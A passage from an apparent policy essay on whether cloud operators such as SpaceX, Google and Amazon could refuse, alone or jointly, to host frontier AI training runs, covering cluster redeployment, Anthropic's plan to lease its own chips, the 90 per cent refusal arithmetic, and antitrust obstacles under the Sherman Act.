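A shortage also makes it easy for an operator to replace its customer. American companies selling shares to the public must file any contract on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX told the SEC on 1 June that its Anthropic agreements did not meet this test. Cape Fear Advisors report that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models.

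SpaceX had a motive to say this because it wanted to avoid filing the contracts. But it was writing to a regulator, and Google signed its own deal four days later. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports a price of $920 million a month. In November, Johnsen said that many customers were "knocking on our door".

SpaceX would still struggle to find one tenant for machines that earn $3.1 billion a month, though it could divide them among several. Demand has also changed quickly. Colossus was reportedly using less than half its capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. SpaceX's Nvidia chips are about the easiest to redeploy. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them, UA.News reports.

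The case for refusing also depends on what the operator does with the empty cluster, which the earlier calculation of what a refusal can achieve left out. If SpaceX cut off Anthropic for safety reasons and used the machines to train Grok, it would replace one frontier run with another. The public would be safer only if Grok were less dangerous or SpaceX took better precautions. The same would apply to Google's models if Google took the machines. A refusal might even make matters worse, since a developer that had answered the operator's questions honestly could lose its cluster to a rival that nobody had questioned.

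An operator can avoid this by refusing a kind of run rather than a particular customer. For example, it could announce that it won't host any run above 10^26 operations unless an outside evaluator has approved the developer's safety tests and its plans for stopping. It would have to apply the rule to the next tenant and to its own models. SpaceX would then gain nothing for Grok by refusing Anthropic, and outsiders would have better reason to believe that safety was the motive. The operator could still use the cluster for serving, science and smaller models, but it would lose the highest bidder whenever that bidder won't accept the tests.

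### Anthropic's move to its own chips

Anthropic plans to lease chips and have other companies house and run them, which would make cloud operators less necessary. It says the plan, called Anthropic Direct, is meant to reduce its dependence on hosts that are also competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and could learn things about its business that help them compete. Anthropic also expects Direct to save money in the long term, and says the plan will take a growing share of its investment in computing.

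Anthropic is developing about a dozen big data centers in North America, according to a Financial Times report summarised in newmoney's *Anthropic*. One of them, River Bend in Louisiana, should open in 2027 and supply about 245 megawatts, not much less than the roughly 290 megawatts estimated for Astra's cluster. Hut 8 is building it to Anthropic's specifications, and Anthropic will control the chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, while spending only $482 million on its own property and equipment in six months.

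Other companies therefore still own most of what Anthropic will use, but they learn little about the training from owning it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the first deal in which a new company borrowed to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic raised $35 billion, most of it backed by Broadcom. Epoch AI describes five companies that have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers, with Google offering support if the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying rent. These lenders and guarantors have studied whether Anthropic can pay, but they can't judge from that whether its next model is safe.

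As Direct grows, less of Anthropic's computing will run where a cloud operator can watch the chips and take back the machines. A duty to ask questions and pause a run is hard to assign when a bank financed the chips, a special-purpose company owns them, and a builder supplies the electricity.

Anthropic's fear of competitors would be reason enough for the plan, and a host that claimed a right to judge its models would give it another. Operators that use their power to stop a run will therefore probably lose some customers, though this will take years. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the machines. If its spending falls short, "we must pay Google the difference", it told investors, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Those terms make it expensive for Anthropic to leave by choice.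 They might not bind it if Amazon wrongly cut it off, because Anthropic can end that agreement if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

### Refusing together

A developer can replace any one operator, but perhaps not all of them at once. If every operator with a suitable cluster refuses a run, a developer without its own machines can't train the model until somebody builds another cluster.

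The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that strangers who could prevent a harm only by acting together may be responsible for failing to organise themselves. In one of her examples, passers-by could save an injured man if they agreed on what to do, but they don't, and he dies. Cloud operators have a stronger reason to organise than those strangers because they know one another, have lawyers and engineers, and have months between the announcement of a large cluster and the start of training. If they foresee that they may all need to refuse a run someday, it looks negligent to wait until the emergency to discuss how they would do it.

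An agreement among operators would also reduce what each one loses by refusing a training run, because no participant would gain by accepting it. An operator that refuses alone loses the contract to a competitor.

Without an agreement among operators, a few willing ones would be enough to make the others' refusals ineffective. If five operators have suitable clusters and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous run, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The developer would therefore find a host about 41 per cent of the time. In practice, operators that saw the same evidence would probably reach similar conclusions, which would make a unanimous refusal more likely if they judged the danger correctly.

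When one operator misjudges a run, or disguises commercial rivalry as concern for the public, the developer can limit the damage by moving to another. If operators wrongly refuse a run together, the developer loses that protection. The case for a duty to organise is therefore strongest for agreeing on tests and an appeal procedure in advance, with outsiders judging the results, and weakest for an informal agreement among executives to cut off a particular company.

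### What stands in the way

Competition law is an obvious obstacle to operators jointly refusing a developer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements among competitors not to supply a customer. Courts treat some boycotts as automatically illegal and weigh the effects of others. Safety isn't a simple defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An agreement to require a neutral safety test is easier to defend than a ban on price competition, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all compete with the developers they would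 be refusing. Hindustan Times reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's ties with its cloud providers have already attracted antitrust scrutiny.

Operators have some lawful options. Each can adopt and publish its own policy, as long as it decides alone. An independent body could write a standard through a procedure open to developers, and each operator could choose whether to apply it. Operators can also lobby together for a law. The Defense Production Act allows the US government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but it was written mostly to expand production and is poorly suited to a pact to withhold computing. Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption for pausing runs that fail a specified test.

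An American agreement wouldn't bind foreign clouds. Anthropic has a six-year deal for 133 megawatts in Norway, according to Forkast. That is less than half the estimated power of Astra's cluster, so an Astra-sized run there would take at least twice as long with similar chips. An agreement that leaves out foreign operators might still delay the largest runs considerably, but the delay would shrink as those operators grew. Including them would make an agreement harder to reach and would expose the participants to several countries' competition laws.

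Developers' own clusters are a bigger gap in a joint refusal. If operators refused only their tenants, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop, but three of their largest rivals, Google, Meta and SpaceX, could go on training on their own clusters. The participants would therefore have to submit their own runs to the same tests. Anthropic Direct widens the gap further, because a joint refusal would then need the cooperation of data-center builders and chip lessors as well as clouds.

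The operators would also give up a great deal of money. Amazon and Google both rent machines to Anthropic, and they have invested about $18 billion and $23 billion in it respectively. They and Microsoft also sell its models to their customers, and these sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A company that earns money from a developer in all three ways is unlikely to propose a rule that could interrupt that income.

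Developers might be more willing than their hosts to accept a shared hosting rule. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that it will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A rule that covered its rivals, including the operators' own AI divisions, would meet that condition. Anthropic could ask for such a rule when it next negotiates with Amazon or Google, which would find a customer's request harder to dismiss than a philosopher's argument.
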